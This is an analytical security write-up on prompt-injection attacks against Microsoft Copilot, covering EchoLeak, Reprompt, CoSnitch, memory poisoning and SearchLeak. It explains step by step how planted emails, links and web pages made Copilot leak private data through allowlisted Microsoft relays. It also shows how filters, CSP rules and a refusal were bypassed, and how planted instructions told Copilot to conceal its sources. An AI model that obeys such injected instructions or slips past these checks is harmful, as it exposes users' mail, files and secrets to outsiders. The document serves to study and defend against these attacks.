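Rehberger's and Logue's attacks worked only if the user clicked a link. In January 2025, seven months before Logue's report, a team called Aim Labs told Microsoft about an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click. An outsider sent an email, the user later asked Copilot a routine question, and the user's browser sent private data to the outsider while displaying the answer.

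The team, at the security company Aim Security, named the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft gave it the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team got past four barriers: a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links, a similar restriction on images, and a Content Security Policy.

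### How an unopened email reached the model

Copilot searches the user's emails, files and chats for passages relevant to a question and adds them to it, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Many such systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They convert the question in the same way and pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Outsiders can't inspect Copilot's search engine, so Ravia only assumes it works this way.

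An email about one subject matches only a few questions. An outsider could research what employees are likely to ask, but Ravia considers that a poor way to get an email retrieved. The alternative, which he calls *RAG spraying*, is to cover many subjects, either with many emails or with one long email that the search engine splits into passages. Aim Labs sent a long email with sections on routine office matters and put the instructions in each section. If Maria asked Copilot how to apply for leave, the search could return the outsider's passage on leave along with her employer's real policy, even if she had never opened the email.

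The attack still depended on what the user asked. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that the user in Aim's demonstration video asks about a subject the email mentions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate. EchoLeak needed no click, but some users might never have asked a question that triggered it.

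Once Copilot had retrieved the email, everything else in the model's context was at risk, including the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had fetched for the question, and details such as the user's name. The attacker didn't need to know what was there, because the email had the model choose the most sensitive item. Ravia doesn't describe a further mailbox search like the one in Rehberger's 2024 attack, so the value of the stolen data probably depended on what the user was working on.

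Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bing Chat didn't need a click either, but the user had to have the attacker's page open. With EchoLeak, an attacker could email the instructions to anyone and wait. This is a real advance for attackers, but a smaller one than Reddy and Gujral (2025) suggest in their case study, *EchoLeak*. Researchers had already used prompt injection to extract data from several working products, although the case study describes earlier attacks as largely theoretical. EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers, with no known victims.

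### The filters on instructions, links and images

Microsoft's first barrier was an injection classifier, meant to stop planted instructions before they reached the model. It failed because an instruction to an assistant can look like an ordinary request to a colleague.

As a second barrier, Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before the user could click them, apparently to leave only links to safe destinations, such as the organisation's own pages. This may be the change Rehberger noticed in 2024, when Copilot seemed to stop rendering links.

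But Markdown has more than one notation for a link. The filter caught the common notation but missed another that the chat window also turned into a clickable link. Microsoft had assumed that the filter would recognize the same links as the chat window. In his note on EchoLeak, Willison credits Microsoft for restricting links at all and attributes the failure to its forgetting the lesser-known format.

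A check in the program that displays the answer would have been harder to bypass. That program has to produce an ordinary web link whatever notation the model uses, so it could inspect the destination at that point. A filter that works on the text beforehand has to recognize every notation the display program accepts.

Getting past the link filter gave Aim Labs a one-click attack, much like Rehberger's. The third barrier, the restriction on images, was meant to prevent the more serious version, in which the browser makes the request by itself. Copilot removed outside images from its answers the same way it removed outside links, and it missed the corresponding notation for images. Because of this same oversight, the attack no longer needed a click.

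The browser now tried to load an image from the outsider's server, but the CSP blocked it. Microsoft had added the same kind of protection to Bing Chat in 2023. Aim Labs had to find a way to send data out through a domain on the allowlist.

### How SharePoint and Teams passed the data on

The allowlist, which Ravia reproduces, had 29 distinct entries, compared with the four hosts that Bing Chat's page had allowed. Eleven of the 29 were *wildcards*, which cover every host under a domain. One covered all of Teams' hosts, another all of Bing's, and a third every SharePoint site.

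Allowing SharePoint's domain was risky because any customer, including an attacker, can set up a site there, and the browser would request an image from it. But the attacker also had to see what the request contained. Microsoft had made that difficult by no longer letting SharePoint site owners run their own programs on its servers or pass text from a web address to its tool for automated tasks.

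Aim Labs eventually found a SharePoint service that fetches outside material to embed in a site. The service read the material's location from the URL the browser requested, so it could relay a request from a trusted domain to an outside server. This worked only if the victim had signed in to SharePoint and accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Few people would accept one from a stranger, so the researchers kept looking.

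They found a better relay in Teams, in the service that fetches pictures for link previews. It required no invitation. The data left in four steps:

1. The model wrote an image address on a Teams host. Inside this address was a second one, which pointed to the outsider's server and contained the secret.
2. The browser compared the Teams host with the allowlist, found a match and sent the request.
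3. The Teams server read the second address as the location of a preview picture and requested it. The user's browser played no part in this request, so the CSP couldn't block it.
4. The outsider's server received the request and recorded the address, including the secret.

All of this happened while the answer was loading. According to Reddy and Gujral, the user would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it as a source, so nothing in Copilot's answer indicated where the instructions had come from.

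Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, but it was a relay, since Microsoft's server made the second request itself.

Positive Security's *MS Teams* (2021) explains that the Teams service fetches preview images through Microsoft's servers so that the site hosting an image doesn't learn the viewer's IP address, which can indicate roughly where the viewer is. This protects privacy in Teams, but the service became a risk when Copilot's page accepted images from the same domain, because an outsider could then influence which addresses the page requested.

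Positive Security had warned Microsoft in March 2021 that a closely related part of the service would fetch any address, including addresses inside Microsoft's own network. Microsoft closed the report that month without a fix, and the researchers found the same behaviour when they tested it again in December. They were concerned that an attacker could probe Microsoft's internal systems, and Microsoft 365 Copilot didn't yet exist. But anyone who later reviewed the domains on Copilot's allowlist could have found a public description of a Teams service that fetched addresses without filtering them.

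Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and technology chief, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". That explains why the first barrier failed better than it explains the other three failures. The link and image filters missed a standard notation, and the allowlist included a domain with a relay on it. Both are ordinary web security mistakes with ordinary, deterministic fixes.

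### What Aim Labs meant by an "LLM scope violation"

Ravia thinks the main warning sign in the attack was that an email from outside the organisation referred to data beyond the email itself. He calls this an *LLM scope violation*, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

He compares it to a problem on Unix operating systems. Some Unix programs run with their owner's rights even when a less privileged user starts them. If such a program does whatever that user asks, the user gains access to files the system would otherwise refuse to open. In EchoLeak, the email was like the less privileged user and Copilot was like the program, since Copilot could read Maria's messages and the outsider couldn't.

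Ravia introduced the term because he hopes that naming a specific form of prompt injection will help developers build a specific defence, as happened with buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. One type, the stack overflow, got its own name and its own defence, the *stack canary*. This is a known value placed in memory, and the program can detect that something has overwritten it by checking whether it has changed.

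Willison doesn't think the pattern is new or needs a name, because he sees it as the usual result of models being unable to take account of where text came from. He is right about the cause. Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bing Chat also fits Ravia's definition, because text planted in one part of a page made the model send out a password that was in another part.

The term could still usefully describe what a defence should check. A classifier judges whether a text looks like an attack, whereas a defence based on scope would check where an instruction came from and which data the model used in following it, so it wouldn't depend on the wording. To make this reliable, software outside the model would have to track the source of each passage. Aim Security says it has built a guardrail against scope violations and offers it to customers, but Ravia gives no test results for it.

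The user's consent is also hard to determine. Suppose a customer emails Maria to ask which of his invoices are unpaid, and she tells Copilot to draft a reply. Copilot should then look at internal records because of something an outsider wrote. The email has the same effect on Copilot as the one in EchoLeak, except that Maria wants this effect.

Gruss described the design flaw more broadly as the use of trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He told Goldman that a lasting solution would need ad hoc controls or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly. He said researchers could attempt this inside the models, or developers could build mandatory guardrails into the applications around them.

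### From the first report to the fix

Gruss said his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned before reporting the attack in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, then found more related security problems in May. Aim decided not to publish until Microsoft had dealt with those too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch, a server-side fix, to May. Microsoft and Aim published on 11 June.

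Gruss put the total at five months, which he considered very long for a flaw of this kind. He said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new type of vulnerability to them. That may be true, but Microsoft later took nearly as long to deal with the font leak in Copilot's HTML preview, which was much less novel.

Microsoft has published little about the flaw. Its one-sentence description, reproduced in GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is of an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 is more informative. It is based on an attacker needing no account and no action by the victim, so the company accepted that the attack was zero-click. The US National Vulnerability Database's score is based on the same assumptions but is lower, at 7.5, mainly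 because it doesn't include Microsoft's judgement that the damage could extend beyond the flawed component.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "already updated our products to mitigate this issue" and that customers didn't need to do anything. The company was also adding "defense-in-depth measures", meaning extra layers of protection in case one fails. Microsoft didn't say which of the four barriers it had repaired or what the extra layers were. Ravia doesn't describe the fix either.

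### Clues to what the fix changed

Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches "reportedly" introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in certain contexts, and that Copilot now strips the overlooked type of link, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content. The first change would partly close an entry point, and the second would close a channel by removing the outsider's server address before the model could copy it. They cite no source for either change and had no access to Copilot's internals, so this is weak evidence.

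Microsoft doesn't seem to have shut down the Teams relay. On 2 June 2025, after the fix, the developer tmbull asked on a Microsoft forum why some preview images wouldn't load (*Unable to load images in Link Unfurling Card*, 2025). Images from the code-hosting site GitHub did load through the same service, so it was still fetching images from outside Microsoft. A reply the next day, which SC Media attributes to a Microsoft employee, confirmed that the service was meant to fetch and store outside images.

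According to the reply, the service also strictly checks the type of file it receives. These checks wouldn't prevent a leak, because the service sends its request before it has a file to check. But the thread is about Teams, and it doesn't show whether Copilot's page could still load images through the relay. Microsoft may have removed the Teams host from Copilot's allowlist or made the service refuse requests from Copilot.

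Bing apparently stayed on the allowlist, so Microsoft seems not to have limited the list to hosts that can't act as relays. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* quotes Varonis's description of its 2026 SearchLeak attack, which used Bing as a relay "behind a CSP allowlist entry". Outside email also continued to reach the model. The EchoLeak research team, by then at Cato Networks, used it in the three ReLeak attacks that AIAIAI.FYI says Microsoft patched between September and November 2026.

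Microsoft most likely corrected the link and image filter, blocked Copilot's access to the Teams relay, or did both. Either change would have stopped Aim's attack without affecting whether the model obeyed the email. This is an inference from what kept working afterwards, and Microsoft could also have improved its classifier without outsiders being able to tell.

Microsoft's statement that no customer was affected is hard to check for the same reason. Ravia repeats it and says that Aim knew of no victims, but Aim couldn't see other companies' Copilot sessions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists no exploitation in the catalogue entry, but gives no evidence of its own. Microsoft was in a better position to know, because any stolen data would have passed through its own Teams servers and could have left traces there. It hasn't explained how it looked for those traces or how far back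 its records went.

Customers could probably have done little to protect themselves. Ravia says he knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. An expert quoted by SC Media recommended keeping all outside email away from tools like Copilot, which would have worked for any customer able to do it.

### The defences Reddy and Gujral propose

Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, based their case study entirely on public information. They propose many defences and compare eight of them with the steps of the attack. The table below sorts the eight by where they act. Its last column gives Reddy and Gujral's estimate of whether each would stop data from leaving without a click.

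| Defence | What it does | Where it acts | Expected to stop the zero-click leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt partitioning | Labels outside text and tells the model not to obey it | Injection | No |
| Provenance gating | Uses only internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones | Entry point | No |
| Output policy gate | Allows only approved formatting in an answer | Channel | No |
| Address lists | Remove links to unapproved domains | Channel | Yes |
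| Strict CSP | Lets the browser load content only from a short list of hosts | Channel | Yes |
| Signed media proxy | Fetches an outside image only if its address has a valid signature | Channel | Yes |
| Human approval | Requires the user's consent where outside content or sites are involved | Entry point or channel | Yes |
| Outgoing-data monitoring | Looks for secrets and suspicious addresses in what leaves | Channel | No |

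Only prompt partitioning, which resembles Microsoft's Spotlighting, acts on the injection itself. The paper also suggests training models on examples of attacks, filtering incoming text for known attack patterns, and having a second model look for instructions that didn't come from the user. All of these are probabilistic. By the paper's estimate, three of the four defences that would stop the leak act only on exfiltration channels, and the fourth relies on a person to refuse.

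These estimates are theoretical. The paper refers once to "our tests" but says elsewhere that no experiments were run. It also contradicts itself about provenance gating. Its table shows the defense failing to stop the leak, while its text says EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives.

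Provenance gating has limits. The paper acknowledges that it would make Copilot miss some relevant information. Gating also wouldn't have protected Maria's login code in the invented example. She had asked for a summary of both the payroll service's email and the attacker's message, and Copilot would have treated them as the same kind of source because both came from outside the organisation. The paper's stricter rule, under which Copilot summarises an outside item without combining it with anything else, would have protected the code. But Copilot would then have to process each of the morning's emails separately, and it couldn't connect a customer's question with the invoice it refers to.

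A strict CSP also leaves a gap. The paper recommends an allowlist without wildcards, restricted to the application's own hosts. Microsoft owns Teams, so the Teams preview host could qualify for that list if Copilot needed images from it, and the relay would still work. The paper also recommends hardening relays by blocking internal network addresses and limiting redirects. That would have addressed Positive Security's 2021 complaint, but EchoLeak needed only a single request to an ordinary public server.

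The signed media proxy addresses the relay more directly. It would fetch an image only if the application had approved the exact address and attached a short-lived signature. The model couldn't produce a valid signature, so the proxy would reject an address the model wrote on the outsider's instructions. But the protection depends on how the application decides what to sign. If it automatically signed every image address in an answer, it would sign the outsider's too.

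## Reprompt and CoSnitch in 2026: links that start a Copilot session

An allowlist or a signing proxy limits what the user's browser loads. In two attacks that the security company Varonis published in 2026, Copilot itself sent the data, not the browser. It requested a page from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the user's private information. Both attacks worked on the consumer Copilot and began when the user clicked a link to Microsoft's site. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it.

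This entry point should be much easier to close than email, because an assistant loses very little by waiting for the user to press Enter before it runs a prompt from a link. Reprompt and CoSnitch are therefore a test of whether Microsoft can close an entry point when doing so takes little away from the product. Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January 2026 and then had to fix CoSnitch, which came in the same way, in August. Concluding from this that Microsoft failed the test would be too simple, given the dates on which Varonis reported the two attacks.

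### A prompt inside a web address

A web address can contain *parameters*, named pieces of text that control what a page shows. Search engines put the search words in one, so a link can lead straight to a page of results. Copilot accepted a prompt as a parameter, and according to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), opening such a link filled in the prompt and ran it immediately. Varonis credits two other security companies, Tenable and LayerX, with earlier research on the same feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

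Suppose Maria uses the consumer Copilot at home and gets an email offering help with planning a holiday. Checking the link before clicking, as users are usually advised to do, would only reassure her, because it leads to copilot.microsoft.com. If she clicks, Copilot opens in her logged-in session, with access to whatever it has stored about her, and starts on a task that a stranger wrote.

The Hacker News (2026) attributes Reprompt to the inability of AI systems to tell a user's instructions from those sent in a request, which explains only part of the attack. In the email attacks, a better model might have noticed that the planted text didn't come from the user. When a link supplies the prompt, the application puts the outsider's words where the user's would go, so even a perfect model would have no sign that someone else wrote them. Kokatsu's 2024 attack on the sidebar Copilot had the same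 advantage.

The application, however, can identify text that came from a link, because it reads that text from the URL. A deterministic defence would be to fill in the text but not run it until someone presses a key.

### What Reprompt could take

The prompt in the link made Copilot fetch a URL on the researchers' server that contained the user's name. The server replied with a new instruction, Copilot followed it, and the next reply contained another. In its demonstration, Varonis used successive replies to ask for the user's local time, the user's location, everything Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of their last conversation.

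Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) confirms that the researchers extracted the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* adds the user's file access history to that list. The evidence for file access history is weaker, because Varonis mentions a summary of the day's files as something an attacker could ask for, but the published demonstration doesn't include it. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims.

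The theft continued even if the user closed the Copilot tab right after clicking the link. Copilot's requests must therefore have come from Microsoft's servers rather than the user's browser, so a Content Security Policy on Copilot's page could not have stopped them. Security software on the user's computer would also have detected little, because the later instructions passed between Copilot and the attacker's server.

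Varonis says Reprompt differs from EchoLeak because Reprompt needed no question from the user, no plugin and no connected account. This is accurate, but EchoLeak was more serious because it needed no click and reached a company's email and files.

### Why one check didn't cover the whole chain

Copilot had safeguards against this kind of leak. In most cases it wouldn't fetch an address without a plausible reason, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before requesting it. But the researchers found that this protection covered only the first web request, so data that Copilot had removed from that request was sent when the request was repeated. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

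A person or filter checking the link before the task starts can see how the attack begins, but not what data it will take. When Maria clicks the link, the prompt contains no request for her location or her last conversation. Those requests come later from the attacker's server, and the attacker can base each one on the previous answer. If an early answer reveals the victim's industry, for example, the attacker can then request more sensitive information.

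Checking every request would fix the flaw that Varonis found, but it might still be too narrow, because each request in a chain can be harmless on its own. An assistant that looks up the weather has to send a town to a weather site, and one that checks opening hours may need the time. An attacker who collects the town, the time and the topic of a conversation in separate requests gets a profile of the user. The safeguard therefore has to track what private data Copilot has read in the conversation and who chose the addresses it is contacting.

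Varonis advises vendors to keep safeguards in force through repeated actions and follow-up requests, and to treat a prompt from a link as untrusted through the whole task. The second recommendation matters because the prompt in the link had told Copilot to do whatever the server's replies asked. Even a model that obeyed the user and never a web page would have had difficulty, because as far as it could tell, the user had asked it to obey the server. An application that tracked where the first prompt came from could have blocked contact with outside servers until the user typed something.

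### What Microsoft changed in January

Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber. The fix took 135 days, almost exactly as long as the fix for the font leak in Copilot's HTML preview. Varonis published the attack the day after the release.

Varonis's post says that Microsoft had confirmed a patch but doesn't say what the patch did. Microsoft could have closed the entry point by stopping links from running prompts, narrowed the exfiltration channel by extending the leak check to later requests, or made Copilot less likely to follow instructions in a server's reply. It may have made several of these changes, and any one of them might have broken the attack as Varonis demonstrated it.

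Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) notes that the prompt parameter alone only fills in the text box, and the user still has to press Enter. In January, Varonis had written that the same parameter ran the prompt immediately. Microsoft seems to have added the keypress at some point, most likely in the Reprompt fix.

But Varonis doesn't date the change. The January post describes an attack from the previous August, and the CoSnitch post describes research that Varonis had reported by December. If the researchers already needed the keypress in December, Microsoft made the change before the Reprompt fix's official date, perhaps as a first step towards it. If the CoSnitch post describes Copilot as it was in August 2026, the change could have come at any time between August 2025 and then.

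Requiring a keypress is a sound measure, but it depends on users reading the pre-filled prompt before they run it, as Varonis advises. Some won't, especially if the prompt is long and the email that linked to it told them to press Enter. Logue's false login button showed how much an attacker can gain from a good pretext. Still, an attacker who has to persuade someone to run a visible prompt is much worse off than one whose prompt runs before the victim sees it.

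### CoSnitch: a second parameter

CoSnitch removed the need for a keypress. Varonis found an undocumented parameter that, when added to a link containing a prompt, made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. This one extra word in the address disabled the required click or keystroke, which Techzine describes as the control meant to stop outsiders from running commands unnoticed in someone's session.

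The researchers learned of the parameter from Copilot. They asked it how a prompt could run without the user, and it answered that this was impossible. They asked why, and followed each refusal with another question about how the page handled links. While explaining why the trick wouldn't work, Copilot named the parameter, described how it had once behaved and listed the protections that had disabled it. When the researchers built the link anyway, it ran the prompt.

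If Copilot's account was right, Microsoft had already tried and failed to close this entry point. But language models are unreliable sources on how they were built, and Copilot's answer may have combined a real detail about the parameter with a false history. The test proves that the parameter worked, but nothing in Varonis's post independently confirms that Microsoft had ever disabled it.

Once the prompt was running, it could reach far more data than Reprompt had. If the user had connected accounts such as Gmail and OneDrive, Copilot could read entire emails, files and calendar entries. In one test it retrieved an email containing a plain-text password. Copilot encoded what it found, put it into a URL on the researchers' server, and requested that URL with the function it normally uses to fetch and summarise web pages.

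Gmail and the system that grants Copilot access to it worked properly. The user had agreed to let Copilot read the mailbox, expecting it to do so at the user's request. Reprompt needed no connected accounts, and Varonis reported it more than a month before Microsoft announced them for the Windows version. By adding connected accounts, Microsoft made a prompt in a link more dangerous, because by December it could reach a person's whole mailbox.

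CoSnitch attacks the consumer version of Copilot, so it is a stretch for Varonis to present it as a way to steal data from enterprises. A company would be exposed mainly if its employees had connected accounts that contained work material.

Microsoft's advisory on CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) rates it critical, with a CVSS severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The score reflects that the attack is simple and needs no account, but requires the victim to click a link. The advisory credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft. It doesn't specify who found what, but if they found the flaw independently, it can't have been very hard to find.

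### Whether the first fix could have prevented the second attack

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before the Reprompt fix shipped, so the researchers can't have found it by bypassing that fix, and the two successive patches aren't evidence that anyone did. Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report when it released the Reprompt fix, but didn't ship the CoSnitch fix until 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report. Neither company explains the delay. Removing one parameter sounds like a day's work, so the other flaws in the report may have taken longer to fix, or Microsoft may have given the report low priority.

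Microsoft says in its advisory that it has "fully mitigated" the flaw and that customers don't need to do anything. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself* reports that the patch was server-side. Varonis gives the date of the patch but doesn't describe it. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft deleted the parameter, restricted what Copilot may do with a prompt from a link, limited the addresses it may fetch, or changed several things.

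Whether the January fix could have prevented CoSnitch depends on how Microsoft made it. If Microsoft changed only the known parameter, so that it only filled in the text box, the undocumented one would have kept working. If Microsoft had instead made Copilot require a real keypress before running any prompt text that came from a URL, no combination of parameters could have started a session, including ones that nobody at Microsoft remembered. Copilot's link filter had the same weakness in EchoLeak, where it overlooked a notation that a check at the point of display would have caught.

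Fixing the leak check would have been less certain to help. CoSnitch also sent its data out in a URL that Copilot fetched, so restricting which servers Copilot may contact could have stopped it. A check that looks for recognisable secrets might have missed the data because it was encoded.

The August date suggests that CoSnitch still worked, at least in part, for seven months after the January fix, though this is an inference because Varonis doesn't report retesting it in that time. That would fit a narrow January fix better than a broad one. The business product had the same weakness, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes in its account of SearchLeak, which also began with a prompt in a link.

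### Instructions that stay in memory

Along with CoSnitch, Varonis reported a *memory poisoning* flaw, the one that fits least well with the idea of closing exfiltration channels. Copilot's memory stores facts and preferences between conversations, so a user who once mentions being vegetarian needn't repeat it. Memory poisoning means getting an outsider's text into that memory.

In Varonis's test, the user typed a request for Copilot to summarise a web page, which held an ordinary article and a hidden instruction to remember something. Copilot saved the outsider's text to its memory and gave the user a normal summary. The attack needed no special link because the outside text came in with the page, as it had when Greshake attacked Bing Chat in 2023.

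No private data left Copilot at that moment, so there was no exfiltration channel to close. The harm comes later and can occur entirely within the user's own chat. In one of Varonis's examples, the planted memory made Copilot tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. An employee deciding which systems to update first could act on that advice. Willison's lethal trifecta doesn't describe this case because it is a test for data theft. Here an attacker needs only untrusted content and an assistant that can write to its own memory.

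A planted memory can also prepare a later theft, since it could contain an instruction to pass on what Copilot reads in future conversations. The theft would require an exfiltration channel, so closing channels would still help, but the instruction would remain in memory and could work through any channel Microsoft had missed.

Varonis found that the planted text survived password changes, forced logouts and re-enrolment of the user's device, which are the standard steps after someone breaks into an account. These steps lock the intruder out, but an intruder who has poisoned Copilot's memory no longer needs access, because Copilot applies the planted text in every new conversation. The memory had no expiry date, and the only remedy was for the user to find and delete the entry in the settings.

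Microsoft has found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons in a similar way, to write advertising into AI assistants' memories. Its researchers found the prompts in links sent by email during a 60-day period. All of them came from real businesses, including one that sold security products. Microsoft didn't establish how often the prompts worked, but says this varied between assistants and over time. The finding shows that people other than researchers want to write to other people's AI memories, whereas Reprompt and CoSnitch have no known victims. The Hacker News describes an attack on ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, that could also plant lasting instructions in its memory.

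The advertisers' prompts came in through links and Varonis's through a web page, so they need different defences. Requiring a keypress would hinder the advertisers but do nothing about a page that the user has asked Copilot to read. Rehberger suggested that the business Copilot save a memory automatically only when the user's own message clearly asks for it. This would have stopped the web page in Varonis's test, since the user had asked only for a summary. It could fail against a link that runs by itself, because the request to remember would then appear in the user's own message. A vendor would need both measures, or would have to show the user each new memory and ask for approval before saving it.

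Much of the published advice relies on users to check Copilot's memory. United Nations University recommends reviewing the memory settings monthly, and Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* recommends periodic checks for suspicious entries. This is sensible, but Varonis thinks most users never open those settings and many don't know the memory exists.

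Microsoft's advisory classifies CoSnitch as an information disclosure flaw and doesn't mention memory. Varonis says the flaws it reported to Microsoft have been patched, which would presumably stop web pages from writing to memory in the same way. Neither company says whether Microsoft looked for or removed memory entries that outsiders had already planted. Microsoft says users don't need to do anything, but if it didn't remove those entries, anyone whose Copilot had already stored such an instruction would still need to act.

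## SearchLeak in 2026: Bing as a relay

On 15 June 2026, between its posts on Reprompt and CoSnitch, Varonis published an attack that used the same kind of link against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it had said Reprompt didn't affect. The researchers were surprised that a prompt in a link worked there too, because a version for organisations is meant to have extra safeguards.

In SearchLeak, the link only delivered the instructions to Copilot. To get data out, the researchers had to get past a filter on Copilot's answers and a Content Security Policy, both of which Aim Labs had also faced in EchoLeak. The filter worked but ran too late, and the policy trusted Bing, which fetches images from addresses that outsiders supply. Web developers have known about both kinds of flaw for years and know how to fix them.

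### A search page that takes instructions

The attack used Copilot Search, a page for finding emails, meetings and files that is separate from the Copilot chat. Like the consumer Copilot, it accepted text from the web address. Copilot Search passed that text to the model, which followed it as instructions as soon as the page opened, whereas an ordinary search engine would have looked up the words.

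In the demonstration, the link made Copilot find an email and write its subject line into the address of an image. Some services put login codes in subject lines, and the example in Varonis's post contained one. The outsider in Maria's case could have started a login to the payroll service, sent her the link and hoped she clicked it before the code expired. An attacker without a password might instead request a password reset and have Copilot look for the email containing the reset link.

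*SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Dor Yardeni, Varonis's director of cybersecurity research, as saying the attack could reach "everything the user can access". That includes meeting notes and any SharePoint or OneDrive files that Copilot has indexed. The published demonstration extracted only a subject line, but the wider claim is reasonable because Copilot searches all this material with the same permissions. Web servers commonly refuse URLs longer than several thousand characters, so one image URL could carry a code or a paragraph but not a long report.

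### The filter that ran too late

Copilot wrote the image in HTML, the language used to build web pages. Microsoft had anticipated dangerous HTML in Copilot's answers, so a *sanitiser*, a filter that makes such HTML harmless, put the answer inside a code block. This was meant to make the browser show an image tag as text instead of loading the image.

But the sanitiser ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Chat assistants usually *stream* their answers, so the page shows the text while the model is still producing it. During that time, Copilot's page rendered the HTML. The table below follows one answer, with invented times.

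| Time | What happens | Where the login code is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Copilot starts to answer, and the page shows the text as it arrives | In the user's mailbox |
| 2 seconds | The image tag appears, and the browser immediately requests the image | On its way to Bing |
| 3 seconds | Bing requests the outside address | In the attacker's log |
| 6 seconds | Copilot finishes, and the sanitiser turns the tag into plain text | Still in the attacker's log |

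This is a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Many race conditions take repeated attempts to exploit. Varonis gives no success rate for SearchLeak, but the timing favoured the attacker because the browser acted on the tag at once, while the sanitiser ran only after the answer was complete.

The sanitiser recognised the tag and neutralised it, whereas the filter in EchoLeak overlooked a notation. But the browser had already sent the request by the time the sanitiser ran, so it gave no protection and could only change what the user saw.

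A flaw like this is easy to miss in testing. A tester who looked at the finished answer would have found harmless text and concluded that the filter worked. Seeing the leak would have required watching the browser's network requests while the answer was still arriving.

Varonis recommends sanitising the output as the page displays it. This is slightly harder with streamed text, because a tag can arrive in two pieces that each look harmless. The page could hold back a suspicious fragment until the rest arrives, or insert everything as plain text and build only the formatting it needs. Waiting for the whole answer would be the simplest fix, but users would see nothing until it was complete.

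### A policy the browser obeyed

The browser had sent its request to Bing because the policy on Copilot's page allowed images from every host under bing.com. The image's address pointed to Bing's search-by-image feature and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, where the picture to search with supposedly was. Bing's server has to download a picture to analyse it, so it requested the second address, which included the subject line.

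*Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) means making a server fetch an address that an outsider chooses. The usual concern is that the server can reach places the outsider can't, such as machines inside a company's network. Positive Security raised this concern about Teams in 2021. SearchLeak didn't need that kind of access from Bing, because the attacker's server was on the public internet. Bing was useful only because Copilot's page trusted it.

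The browser enforced the policy throughout. As with the Teams relay in EchoLeak, the policy didn't apply to the second request because a Microsoft server made it. The policy would have failed in the same way without the sanitiser.

Another relay wasn't hard to find after EchoLeak. The allowlist that Ravia published in June 2025 used a wildcard to include all of Bing's hosts, and Bing's search by image is a public feature designed to fetch pictures from other sites. Replacing the wildcard with a few named hosts might not have helped, because the image search is on www.bing.com, which was one of the four hosts on Bing Chat's much stricter list in 2023.

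Varonis advises security teams to treat any allowed domain that fetches addresses users supply as a possible exfiltration channel. That is good advice for Microsoft, which writes the policy for Copilot's page, but Microsoft's customers can't edit that policy.

Microsoft can't stop Bing from fetching outside pictures, because the image search would no longer work. It could serve Copilot's pictures from a dedicated host and remove the rest of Bing from the allowlist. Bing could also refuse image searches that start from an image tag on another site. Modern browsers send the server the type of content they are requesting, so Bing could recognize when an image tag is requesting a page of search results.

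### Two repairable flaws and an injection

Varonis points out that the attack needed all three parts. Without the prompt in the link, the attacker couldn't have got HTML into Copilot's answer. Sanitising the answer earlier would have disabled the HTML, and without Bing the policy would have blocked the request. Fixing any one of these would have stopped SearchLeak, but the fixes differ in which other attacks they would stop.

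Microsoft can repair the sanitiser and the allowlist without having to recognise an attacker's wording. It can repair the sanitiser completely by making the page neutralise every image tag before the browser reads it, whatever led the model to write the tag. Removing relays from the allowlist is also deterministic, but someone has to check every service on every allowed host, and check again when a team adds a new one.

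Prompt injection made these flaws worth exploiting. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* calls it the new ingredient that makes old web vulnerabilities dangerous again. On an ordinary website, an attacker who plants an image tag has to write its address in advance, without knowing the victim's secrets, so the tag can't leak much. In SearchLeak, the model looked up the secret and wrote it into the image address.

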